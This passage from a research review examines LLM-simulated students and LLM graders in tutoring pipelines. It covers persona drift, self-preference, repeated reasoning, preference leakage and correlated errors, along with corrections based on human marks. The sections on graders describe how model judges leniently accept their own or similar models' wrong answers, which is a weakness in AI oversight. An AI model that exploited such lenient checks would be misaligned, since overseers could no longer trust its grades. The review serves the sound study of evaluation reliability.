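The published percentages correspond to about 20 matching errors for GPT-4.1 and 74 for the fine-tuned model, out of roughly 900. That difference is too large to be chance, but the fine-tuned model still missed 92% of the errors. A larger fine-tuned model, with 8 billion parameters, matched 6.6%. The researchers then trained both fine-tuned models further to prefer messages that scored well across the measures, which improved most scores slightly but lowered the share of matching errors to between 5% and 6%. The researchers suggest that the models produced too few matching errors for the training to reinforce.

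Three people who had taught or tutored mathematics checked a sample of 190 messages. They judged that a fine-tuned model made the pupil's error 6.1% of the time, compared with 4.1% for GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt and 24.5% for GPT-4.1 with the summary. These percentages are consistent with 3, 2 and 12 cases out of 49. The check confirms that simulators rarely reproduce a pupil's error, but it is too small to confirm that fine-tuning helps them do so.

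GPT-4.1 matched fewer than one in five student errors, even when given a summary written from the conversation it was imitating. A score of 100% is not a realistic expectation, because the same student might make a different mistake on another day. Scarlatos and colleagues say that the highest achievable score is unknown.

The fine-tuned models sounded more like pupils, though they overdid it. Real pupils averaged 4.1 words per message, while one of the fine-tuned models averaged 2.3 and GPT-4.1 averaged 10.9 when its prompt included a real conversation as an example. Some real pupils were chatty and others seemed helpless throughout, but each simulator wrote in much the same way whichever pupil it was imitating.

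### Personas that fade during a conversation

Predicting one message at a time misses a problem that appears only in longer conversations, when the simulator has to build on its own earlier messages. In *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed teachers who had tried tutoring simulated students. According to the summary of these interviews in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), the teachers complained that the simulated students all used complex language, which real learners don't, and lacked emotional responsiveness.

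Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues then measured whether a simulated student keeps its assigned character. They had five models play students with low, moderate or high levels of traits related to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), such as losing focus. Each student talked about its school day with a neutral listener for nine turns. After every three turns, the student model filled in an ADHD questionnaire about itself, and three other models rated the traits visible in those turns. Both scales run from 0 to 36.

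For students with high trait levels, self-ratings moved by only 0.1 points over the conversation, while observers' ratings fell by 4.0 points. A researcher who checked the persona only by asking the model about it would have seen almost no change.

In a second version, the listener's messages followed a script that kept returning to situations such as lectures and homework, and the observers' ratings fell by just 0.1 points. This suggests that the persona may have persisted in the free conversations but had fewer chances to appear, because they drifted to topics where inattention doesn't show. The researchers accept this less worrying explanation as possible. The scripted messages may also produce stability artificially, by repeatedly prompting the same traits. And a stable persona needn't be realistic, since nobody compared these students with people who have ADHD.

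Either explanation is a problem for a tutoring experiment that relies on observed behaviour. The listener taught these students nothing, yet they appeared more attentive by the end. A tutor in the listener's place might have received credit for the change. A control conversation without teaching would show how much of an apparent improvement is drift.

### Simulators trained on one learner at a time

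Yang and colleagues compared the individual simulators of *StudentSim* with GPT-5.4 prompted with information about the same learner. In chess, the trained simulators chose the player's actual move 51.5% of the time, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.4. Maia2, a program that predicts the moves people make at a given rating, did so 45.4% of the time. So most of the advantage over GPT-5.4 comes from training on human games in general, and a smaller part comes from knowing the individual player.

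Gains were smaller in the other two subjects. In mathematics, the simulators chose the same option as the student 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.2% for GPT-5.4. In English writing, they scored 0.56 for reproducing a learner's rate and mix of errors, compared with 0.51.

Yang and colleagues also measure "guidance responsiveness", which is how often a simulator produces the correct answer when given a wrong answer and a tutor's advice. The trained simulators did so in 90.7% of chess cases and 91.8% of mathematics cases, about 20 percentage points more than GPT-5.4 in both subjects.

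This measures how teachable the simulator is, not how closely it resembles real students. A simulator that accepted every correction would score 100%, which no class of real students would. In chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the advice for the study, so there is no record of the real learner's reaction to it. Yang and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted a simulator whose improvement could serve as a reward for training tutors.

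In a chess experiment, players who rated tutors' advice preferred a tutor trained with the simulated student to one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. They judged 90.5% of the first tutor's responses free of misleading factual errors, compared with 71.6% of the second's. But the first tutor's reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a score for teaching style, which the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. These additions may explain the better advice more than a more faithful student does. The experiment also used a general simulator trained on many players, so it did not test the value of imitating individuals.

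### Specifying what the simulated student knows

Yuan and colleagues argue that all these failures stem from what they call the competence paradox, in which a model trained to be broadly capable has to act as if it knew only part of what it knows. Since the model can't forget the rest, they want designers to state exactly what the simulated student has access to. A full specification covers the student's knowledge and strategies, the source of its errors, and how these change with teaching.

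Some pupils believe that a decimal with more digits is always larger, so they say that 0.125 is more than 0.3. A valid simulator of such a pupil has to apply the same belief to similar questions, such as by saying that 0.45 is more than 0.6, and explain its answers in terms of that belief. It should also behave normally where the belief doesn't matter, and correctly say that 0.7 is more than 0.2. If it gets 0.125 and 0.3 wrong but 0.45 and 0.6 right, the first answer was just a slip, and a tutor that diagnosed a misconception would be responding to one the simulator didn't have.

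Yuan and colleagues propose that every study report how fully it has specified its students, on five levels:

- E0: no specification, as with a prompt to act as an average fourth-grader.
- E1: a fixed set of skills or errors.
- E2: skills or errors that change with an outside signal, such as the student's position in a course.
- E3: a stable model of misconceptions or partial methods that causes the errors.
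- E4: a student whose knowledge, and the way it changes, researchers have fitted to data from real learners.

The proposal makes claims about simulated students testable. For example, anyone can check whether an E3 student keeps its misconception when a question is reworded. By the proposal's criteria, *StudentSim* takes its starting answers from real learners' data, as E4 requires, but its response to teaching in chess and mathematics does not come from such data.

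However, the argument is purely theoretical, and Yuan and colleagues concede that a prompt may not make a model follow its specification. GPT-4.1's results with a summary of the pupil's behaviour show how large that problem can be. A specification can also be precise but wrong, since a simulator could reproduce the decimal misconception with perfect consistency in a class where no pupil has it. Levels E0 to E3 require no data from real students, so a higher level doesn't guarantee greater fidelity until E4.

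### Validity depends on the use

One reply to this criticism is that a simulated student doesn't need to resemble a real one in every respect. Yuan and colleagues agree, and recommend judging each simulator by the purpose it serves. A simulator used to pilot test questions has to do worse on the questions that real students find hard. One that supplies answers for a grading study has to make realistic mistakes in realistic proportions. One used to train teachers has to learn at a believable pace, because trainees will come to expect a single hint to be enough if the simulated pupil always masters a topic after one.

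Some uses of simulated students require hardly any resemblance to real ones. When Phung and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to screen programming hints, the model only had to be too weak to fix the bugs reliably without help. To test whether a tutor gives away answers, a researcher needs a simulated student that keeps asking for them. The student's misconceptions don't have to be realistic, because the researcher is looking for answers in the tutor's text.

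With a correlation of about 0.75, the simulated classrooms could help an examiner discard unsuitable draft questions before a trial with real students, as Acquaye and colleagues suggest. They would not be enough to set a pass mark, which depends on the share of correct answers, not just the ranking. They would be useless for testing whether a tutor can diagnose a misconception, because their wrong answers match students' most common ones only slightly more often than by chance.

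The reply therefore justifies using a simulator only where someone has tested the relevant kind of fidelity. For tutoring, that is how realistically the simulated student reacts to teaching, which has the least evidence of the four kinds. Scarlatos and colleagues compared single messages from simulators with those of real pupils and found that even the best simulators seldom made the pupil's mistake. A tutor can't show that it can correct a mistake if the simulated student never makes it.

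## What happens when a model grades its own answers

When one model plays both roles, the grades may be inflated as well as the answers unrealistic. A model that over-marks its own work could be doing so for three reasons:

- Self-preference: it scores its own answer above an equally good answer from another model.
- Repeated reasoning: it makes the same mistake when checking an answer as it made when writing it, so the answer looks right. It would accept that mistake from anyone.
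- General generosity: it over-marks everybody's answers.

All three produce the same inflated grade, but they need different remedies. For example, hiding the author's name doesn't correct a grader that scores every author's answers too high.

### Telling the three apart

Suppose models A and B answer the same questions. Each gets 100 of them wrong, including 50 that both get wrong. Human markers have identified every wrong answer. Each model then grades its own answers and the other model's. The table gives the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks as right. All the numbers are invented.

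| Grader | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 35% |
| B | 25% | 40% |

Grader A accepts 60% of its own mistakes, but it also accepts 35% of B's, so much of its leniency has nothing to do with who wrote the answer. A's mistakes don't seem unusually hard to spot either, since B accepts only 25% of them. If F(A, B) is grader A's rate on B's answers, the two models' combined excess for their own answers is

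[F(A, A) − F(A, B)] + [F(B, B) − F(B, A)] = (60 − 35) + (40 − 25) = 40 points.

This sum cancels each grader's general generosity and each author's tendency to make subtle mistakes, but it still mixes self-preference with repeated reasoning. To separate the two, the researcher splits the other model's mistakes by whether the grader could answer the question itself.

| Grader | Other model's mistakes, where the grader was right | Other model's mistakes, where the grader was also wrong | Its own mistakes |
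|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 40% |

Grader A is lenient in general, accepting 20% of mistakes even on questions it can solve. The rate rises by 30 points on questions it can't solve, which suggests that it repeats the reasoning that led to the mistake. Self-preference adds another 10 points when A wrote the answer. Grader B has no self-preference, although it accepts far more of its own mistakes than of A's.

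The 30-point step needs careful interpretation, because questions that a model gets wrong tend to be hard, and mistakes on hard questions may fool any grader. The human marks are essential throughout because a model that approves more of its own answers might just be right more often.

The 2024 physics study could not use this design because GPT-4 wrote every solution. In Pandit and colleagues' version, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and each other's olympiad proofs. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in Gemini's proofs than in the other two models' proofs, so Gemini's low catch rate on its own work was probably due to mistakes that were harder to see rather than self-preference. Claude was lenient toward all three models, approving nearly every step.

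One result does suggest that authorship matters. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, so it was unfair in rejecting more of the other model's correct work.

### Whether models prefer their own answers

Early evidence of self-preference came from news summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 choose between pairs of unlabelled summaries. For any two of these models, the average probabilities that each chose its own summary over the other's added up to more than 1. If the two models had agreed about quality, the total would have been exactly 1, so at least one model in each pair favoured its own summaries.

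GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models favoured their own summaries more as they got better at recognising them. The researchers took this as evidence that recognition causes the preference, but accepted that a correlation doesn't prove it.

Summaries have no correct answer, so when a model prefers its own, it is hard to tell whether the model is biased or wrote the better summary. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The analysis of accuracy used only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

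Much of the models' preference for their own answers was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution to a mathematics problem, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models were wrong less often, but they tended to choose their own answers more often when those answers were wrong.

The model may have chosen the wrong solution 86% of the time because it favoured its own work, or because it couldn't tell which solution was right, having just failed the same problem. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader chooses the replacement just as often, authorship makes no difference.

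On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. With the control, GPT-4 no longer preferred its own weaker news summaries and was more likely to vote for other models' weaker summaries than for its own. GPT-5 judged which summaries were weaker.

Some larger models still showed considerable self-preference, which the average obscures. On the mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong, it gave its own solution an average of 54.1% of its vote and other models' wrong solutions 34.1%. This 20-point gap is more than a third of its original self-preference, though it is based on only 20 problems. On the factual questions, 19 of the model's original 62 points remained. Llama 3.1 8B had almost no self-preference left on either set.

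These experiments also made models choose between two answers, whereas a teacher model usually grades one at a time. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared the two formats using open models and found much more self-preference when models chose between two answers. The figures from paired comparisons therefore probably overstate self-preference in ordinary grading.

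### Why models miss their own mistakes

If self-preference explains only a small part of the leniency, repeated reasoning becomes a more important explanation. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of questions, with each checker judging one answer at a time. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

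Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were in content. The more similar the solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers, even when the models came from different families. This fits repeated reasoning better than self-preference, since neither model was grading its own work. However, the measure may also reflect similarities in style.

The practical question is how much a check improves the answers. Lu and colleagues measured this as

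gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

If 60% of a model's answers are correct, but 75% of those it accepts after checking them are correct, the gain from self-checking is 15 points. This gain was close to zero for the strongest models tested, which were from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

Lu and colleagues suggest that models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek already check their work while writing it. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The first check missed any mistakes that remain, so a second check by the same model is unlikely to find them.

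How well a model can catch its own errors also depends on the subject. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, so even a model that couldn't solve it may notice a repeated digit. But checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that gets a fact wrong has little chance of noticing when it grades itself.

### Relabelling an answer as a student's

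The teacher model usually receives the answer in a new conversation, described as a student's work. Research on self-correction suggests that this helps with some errors. Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models of that time struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse.

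Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested how much of this difficulty depends on where the error appears. In one condition, he put a mistake such as "1 + 1 = 3" into the model's own unfinished reply and let it continue. In the other, he put the identical mistake into the user's message. The "blind spot" is

1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply / share corrected in the user's message).

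Fourteen models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to correct a mistake in their own reply than the same mistake in a user's message. At that rate, a model that corrected 80% of users' mistakes would correct only about 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but did not use it.

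In Tsui's tests, models trained to reason before answering had little or no blind spot. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models without reasoning training can also recover from errors planted in their own reasoning.

Relabelling seems to help much less with mistakes that the model made itself. Tsui's planted errors weren't produced by the model, and many were easy for it to detect. When he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the rest may have been beyond the models' ability to correct.

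Presenting the answer in a new conversation and labeling it a student's therefore removes the disadvantage a model has when the error is in its own reply, but it can't give the model knowledge it lacked when it wrote the answer. However, Tsui measured whether the model went on to give the right answer, and a model might catch more mistakes if explicitly asked for a grade.

### When the grader is related to the student model

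Self-preference can also lead a grader to favor models trained on its output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another.

The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own trainee exceeds the average win rate that the two judges in a pair give that trainee. If GPT-4o picks its own trainee in 60% of comparisons and Gemini picks that trainee in 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's excess is 10 percentage points, or 20% of the average. Li and colleagues averaged the two judges' excesses to get the pair's score. The score uses the same two-by-two design as before, but without human marks.

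The table shows scores for trainees of GPT-4o and Gemini, grouped by the judge's relationship to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

The bias was also large for the pair of Llama and Gemini, at 16.4%, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Both large scores involve Gemini, so Gemini may have been the main source of the bias. Alternatively, GPT-4o and Llama may write so similarly that neither could favour its own trainee's style.

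The judges could not reliably identify their own trainees' answers, so this bias doesn't seem to require recognition. The bias was smallest for mathematics and larger for writing and programming. In a student-teacher pipeline, a small open student model may therefore not be independent of the grader if its developers trained it on the grader's output, which developers often don't disclose.

### Whether the effect has shrunk

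Pombal and colleagues provide the most recent measurements, for 12 graders including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model decided whether an answer met specific yes-or-no criteria, rather than giving an overall grade. In one experiment, the criteria were instructions such as "no commas", and in another, the model judged whether a program passed a particular test. A computer could verify both kinds of criteria.

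Each grader's false-acceptance rate for its own answers was divided by its average rate for unrelated models' answers. This cancels out the grader's general leniency, so a ratio of 1 means it accepts its own wrong answers at the same rate as those of unrelated models.

| Grader | Correct verdicts on code | Ratio on code | Ratio on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 1.3 |
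| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.1 |

GPT-5's ratio on code is very large, but a ratio can be large because its denominator is tiny. A model that accepted 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures would also have a ratio of 20. On the instructions, the ratios for the first three models in the table are statistically compatible with 1.

The ratio also doesn't separate self-preference from a model repeating the reasoning that led to its wrong answer. GPT-5's failed programs are all for problems it got wrong, while many of the other models' failures are on problems it could solve. In the invented example, grader B has a ratio of 40/25, or 1.6, without any self-preference.

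Pombal and colleagues partly addressed this by grouping the programs by how hard they were for all 12 graders to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, so the programs' difficulty for graders in general doesn't explain it. But gpt-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group. Replacing GPT-5's failed programs with other models' failed programs for the same problems, as Roytburg and colleagues did with older models, would show how much of GPT-5's ratio is due to self-preference.

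Models also differed in how much they favored their own answers on medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher than its general leniency would predict, compared with 1.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reference for these comparisons was a majority vote of five models, which may share errors.

Strong graders now make few mistakes when grading checkable work, so they are less lenient overall on that work. Their tendency to miss more errors in their own answers than in other models' answers has not clearly shrunk, and it is very large for GPT-5 on code. These models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for their successors.

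### What each remedy removes

Hiding the author's name removes only the part of self-preference that depends on the name. Names can affect a grader's preferences, at least in older models. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on one of two sets of news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary wrongly labelled as their own, but swapping the labels on the other set made no clear difference. Most of the experiments above already used unlabelled answers, so hiding names would not remove the effects they found. A grader can still recognise its own style, repeat its own reasoning, or grade every answer generously.

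Paraphrasing is meant to remove the style as well. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models compare answers to reading-comprehension questions. Replacing two words of the grader's own wrong answer with synonyms made the grader more likely to choose another model's correct answer. The same changes had less effect when a different model did the grading, so they probably worked by making the answer harder to recognize as the grader's own.

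A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. When the grader rewrote the other model's answer in its own words, it became more likely to choose its own wrong answer. With the difference in style gone, it apparently chose the answer it agreed with. Paraphrasing can therefore reduce self-preference based on style, but it does not stop the grader from repeating the reasoning behind its own answer or from grading too generously in general. In a study of grading, paraphrasing could also accidentally correct or alter the student's mistake.

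Using a grader from another developer removes direct self-preference, unless one model learned from the other's output. Results from Lu and colleagues suggest that it also makes the grader less likely to repeat the answering model's reasoning, to the extent that the two models reason differently. It doesn't correct leniency toward all answers, and can make it worse. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4 would have avoided self-grading in the olympiad test, but Claude approved nearly everything. Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes.

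Pombal and colleagues graded answers by a majority vote of a panel of models from five families. This reduced the bias toward the members' own answers but didn't eliminate it, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The quality of the panel's members mattered more than their variety.

An answer key should help most against repeated reasoning, because the grader no longer has to solve the problem. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, official solutions made graders less likely to accept wrong answers, but those graders were marking another model's work. The closest evidence on self-grading comes from Pombal and colleagues' code tests, where GPT-5 missed its own failures even with exact criteria. The criteria stated what the program should do, but the grader still had to work out what the program did. A grader with a key can therefore still repeat its earlier reasoning when it checks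 the steps, and the key doesn't directly address self-preference. None of these experiments compared grades for a model's own answers and other models' answers both with and without a key.

Human marks are the best way to correct a grader's general leniency. Li and colleagues tested several corrections with GPT-4 as the grader, on comparisons that people had already judged. Some of the answers came from models trained on GPT-4's output. They measured bias as GPT-4's error rate in favour of those models minus its error rate against them. Adjusting its verdicts using a separate calibration set cut the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points, while paraphrasing the answers did not reduce it (18.7 points).

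## Mistakes that student and teacher models share

Choosing a teacher model from a different developer rules out self-grading but doesn't make the two models' errors independent. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, which contains textbooks and popular misconceptions, so two models can make the same mistake without either having learned it from the other.

Errors are correlated when two models are wrong on the same questions more often than chance would produce, but their wrong answers may still differ. If a student model gets 2/6 for 1/2 + 1/4 and the teacher model gets 1/8, both are wrong, but the teacher will still reject the student's answer. If the teacher also gets 2/6, the two models share an error, and the teacher will mark the answer as right.

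A common measure of shared errors is "agreement when both are wrong":

A = (questions on which both models give the same wrong answer) / (questions on which both are wrong).

On four-option questions, chance alone would give an agreement of one third.

### How often models agree on a wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models on two public leaderboards chose the same answer when both were wrong. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to marking. The models' deviations from the human ratings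 correlated with one another at about 0.65.

They then estimated which features of a pair are associated with higher agreement. The table gives the effects in percentage points. The last row adds up their estimates for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not available |
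| Both more accurate | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, models' accuracy matters far more to how often they make the same mistakes than whether they share a developer. Strong models tend to share more of their errors, so a pipeline designer who tries to avoid self-grading by pairing two strong models from different companies may still get a student and teacher with many of the same mistakes. The overlap can also be impossible to predict from the models' names. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

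Some of this agreement may not come from a weakness the models share. Examiners write wrong options to be tempting, so people would probably also agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time. And when the answer key is wrong, two models that both find the right answer will appear to share an error, which will happen more often with accurate models. Neither effect seems likely to explain rates two to three times as high as chance, but both make it harder to tell from the figures how often models share real mistakes.

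### What shared errors do to a set of grades

Suppose a student model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 700 right. The teacher model has no answer key, so it answers the questions itself, gets 800 right, and accepts every student answer that matches its own.

If the two models' errors are independent, the teacher is right on 80% of the 700 questions the student got right, so it accepts 560 correct answers. It is wrong on 60 (20%) of the 300 questions the student got wrong, and picks the same wrong option as the student on a third of those, so it accepts 20 wrong answers.

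Now suppose the errors are correlated. The teacher still gets 800 questions right, but 150 of its 200 errors fall on questions the student also got wrong. It gives the same wrong answer as the student in 60% of those cases, the average on Helm, so it now accepts 90 wrong answers. The other 50 errors fall on questions the student got right, so it accepts 650 of the student's right answers.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
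|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 700 | 560 | 650 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 300 | 20 | 90 |
| Student's score according to the teacher | 58% | 74% |
| Wrong answers caught | 93% | 70% |
| Gradings that are correct | 84% | 86% |

When its errors correlate with the student's, the teacher grades more answers correctly but is much worse at detecting mistakes. It rejects 90 fewer right answers and accepts 70 more wrong ones. A study that reported only grading accuracy would rank this second teacher higher, even though it misses more than four times as many mistakes. The second teacher is clearly worse for tutoring, because a student gets no help with a mistake that the teacher accepts.

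Giving the same wrong answer accounts for only part of the increase in false acceptances. If the teacher were wrong on the same 150 questions but agreed with the student on only a third of them, it would accept 50 wrong answers. So being wrong on the same questions adds 30 false acceptances, and giving the same wrong answer adds another 40. In the intermediate case, the teacher would also reject 50 right answers, so the reported score would be exactly 70%, which matches the student's true score even though 100 answers are misgraded.

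Shared errors also distort comparisons between student models. Kim and colleagues tried using one model as the judge, with its answers as the key for all the others. Each judge scored models less accurate than itself too high, especially those from its own developer, and scored more accurate models too low. A judge credits weaker models for every error they share with it and gives stronger models no credit for correctly answering questions that it got wrong.

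Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove an extreme version of this for two-option questions. If every student model correctly answers all the questions that the judge does, the judge ranks the students in reverse order. Each extra question that a better student gets right is one that the judge got wrong, so the judge counts it as a mistake. They also show that a high share of correct gradings guarantees little. A judge that grades 86% of answers correctly can misstate a student's score by up to 14 percentage points in either direction. Two students would have to differ by more than 28 points before the judge's grades were certain to rank them correctly.

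### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

Raw agreement between two models is hard to interpret, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for this with a measure called CAPA, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

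κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For models that are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of questions with k options, chance agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1).

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, but the measure also works with final answers alone. In the worked example, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2/3 = 0.58, so the independent case scores 0 and the correlated case scores (0.74 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.38. CAPA rises both when models fail on the same questions and when they give the same wrong answers, whereas agreement when both are wrong measures only the second.

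Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favor models that resemble them. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the solutions. The researchers measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama got 51% of the multiple-choice versions right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

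Across all the pairs, a student's similarity to the judge had an average correlation of 0.84 with the score it received. Much of that correlation is legitimate, because accurate students deserve high marks and also resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, with the three largest judges at the lower end. The bias therefore extends beyond self-preference to any model that makes similar mistakes. As Goel and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. To test that, someone would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

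They also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. This fits the pattern Kim and colleagues found using a different measure, although both studies used multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier.

### Correcting the score with human marks

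A teacher model's right-or-wrong grading has two rates. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The observed score, meaning the share of all answers that the teacher accepts, mixes right answers that it correctly accepts with wrong answers that it lets through:

observed score = true score × sensitivity + (1 − true score) × (1 − specificity).

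Solving for the true score gives the correction:

true score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model grading, with both rates estimated from answers that people have also marked.

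In the correlated case above, sensitivity is 650/700, or 0.929, and specificity is 210/300, or 0.70. The formula gives (0.74 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.929 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.70, which is the student's true score.

Suppose the researchers had instead measured the teacher's sensitivity and specificity on a different student model whose errors were independent of the teacher's. They would have found values of 0.80 and 0.933, and the formula would give (0.74 + 0.933 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.933 − 1), or about 0.92. The correction would increase the overestimate from 4 points to 22.

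Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if the human-marked set has a different share of right answers from the set being graded, so researchers can deliberately include plenty of wrong answers. But the formula assumes that the teacher accepts right answers at the same rate in both sets, and that it does the same for wrong answers. Shared errors break that assumption when the student changes, because the teacher's specificity then depends on which mistakes the student makes. The human-marked answers must therefore come from the same student model as the answers being graded.

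Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case. Two judge models read the reasoning that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave on multiple-choice questions, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The judges' prompt presented it as a student's reasoning. The table shows the biology results for one judge, Mistral Large, in percent.

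| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 74.6 | 98.8 |
| Specificity | 34.8 | 39.5 |
| True score | 76.6 | 71.8 |
| Observed score | 69.9 | 82.6 |
| Score corrected with Qwen's rates | 24.4 | 57.7 |

Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better than the other student, but the raw grades showed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both students with Qwen's rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, so a researcher would have confidently reported the wrong winner.

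The largest difference is in how many right answers the judge accepted, so shared errors are not the main cause here. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's right answers, so the cause is probably how Gemma 3 wrote them. Rates can therefore fail to carry over for reasons unrelated to the models' errors.

Even correcting a score with the right student's rates doesn't always make it more accurate. Qwen's score, corrected with its own rates, was 14 points too low, a larger error than in the raw score. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen, so it magnified any sampling error in the rates more than twofold. For Gemma 3 this number was 0.09, and the 95% interval for a score corrected with its own rates ran from 0 to 100%.

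Fiedler got better results from PPI++, which starts from the average human mark and uses the judge's grades only to refine it. When the judge is poor, PPI++ gives its grades little weight. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

### How many human marks a teacher model can save

If people have to mark some of each student model's answers anyway, the teacher model's grades may add little. Suppose people mark 200 random answers from the correlated example and find 140 right and 60 wrong. The table gives the resulting 95% margin of error for the student's score if the teacher can grade an unlimited number of further answers, calculated from the formulas in Lee and colleagues and in Dorner and colleagues.

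| Method | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| The 200 human marks alone | ±6.4 |
| Correction formula | ±7.3 |
| Best possible combination | ±4.8 |

The correction formula does worse than using the human marks alone, because it uses those marks only to estimate the two rates and ignores their direct evidence about the score. Lee and colleagues found the same in practice on human votes from Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat the human marks alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

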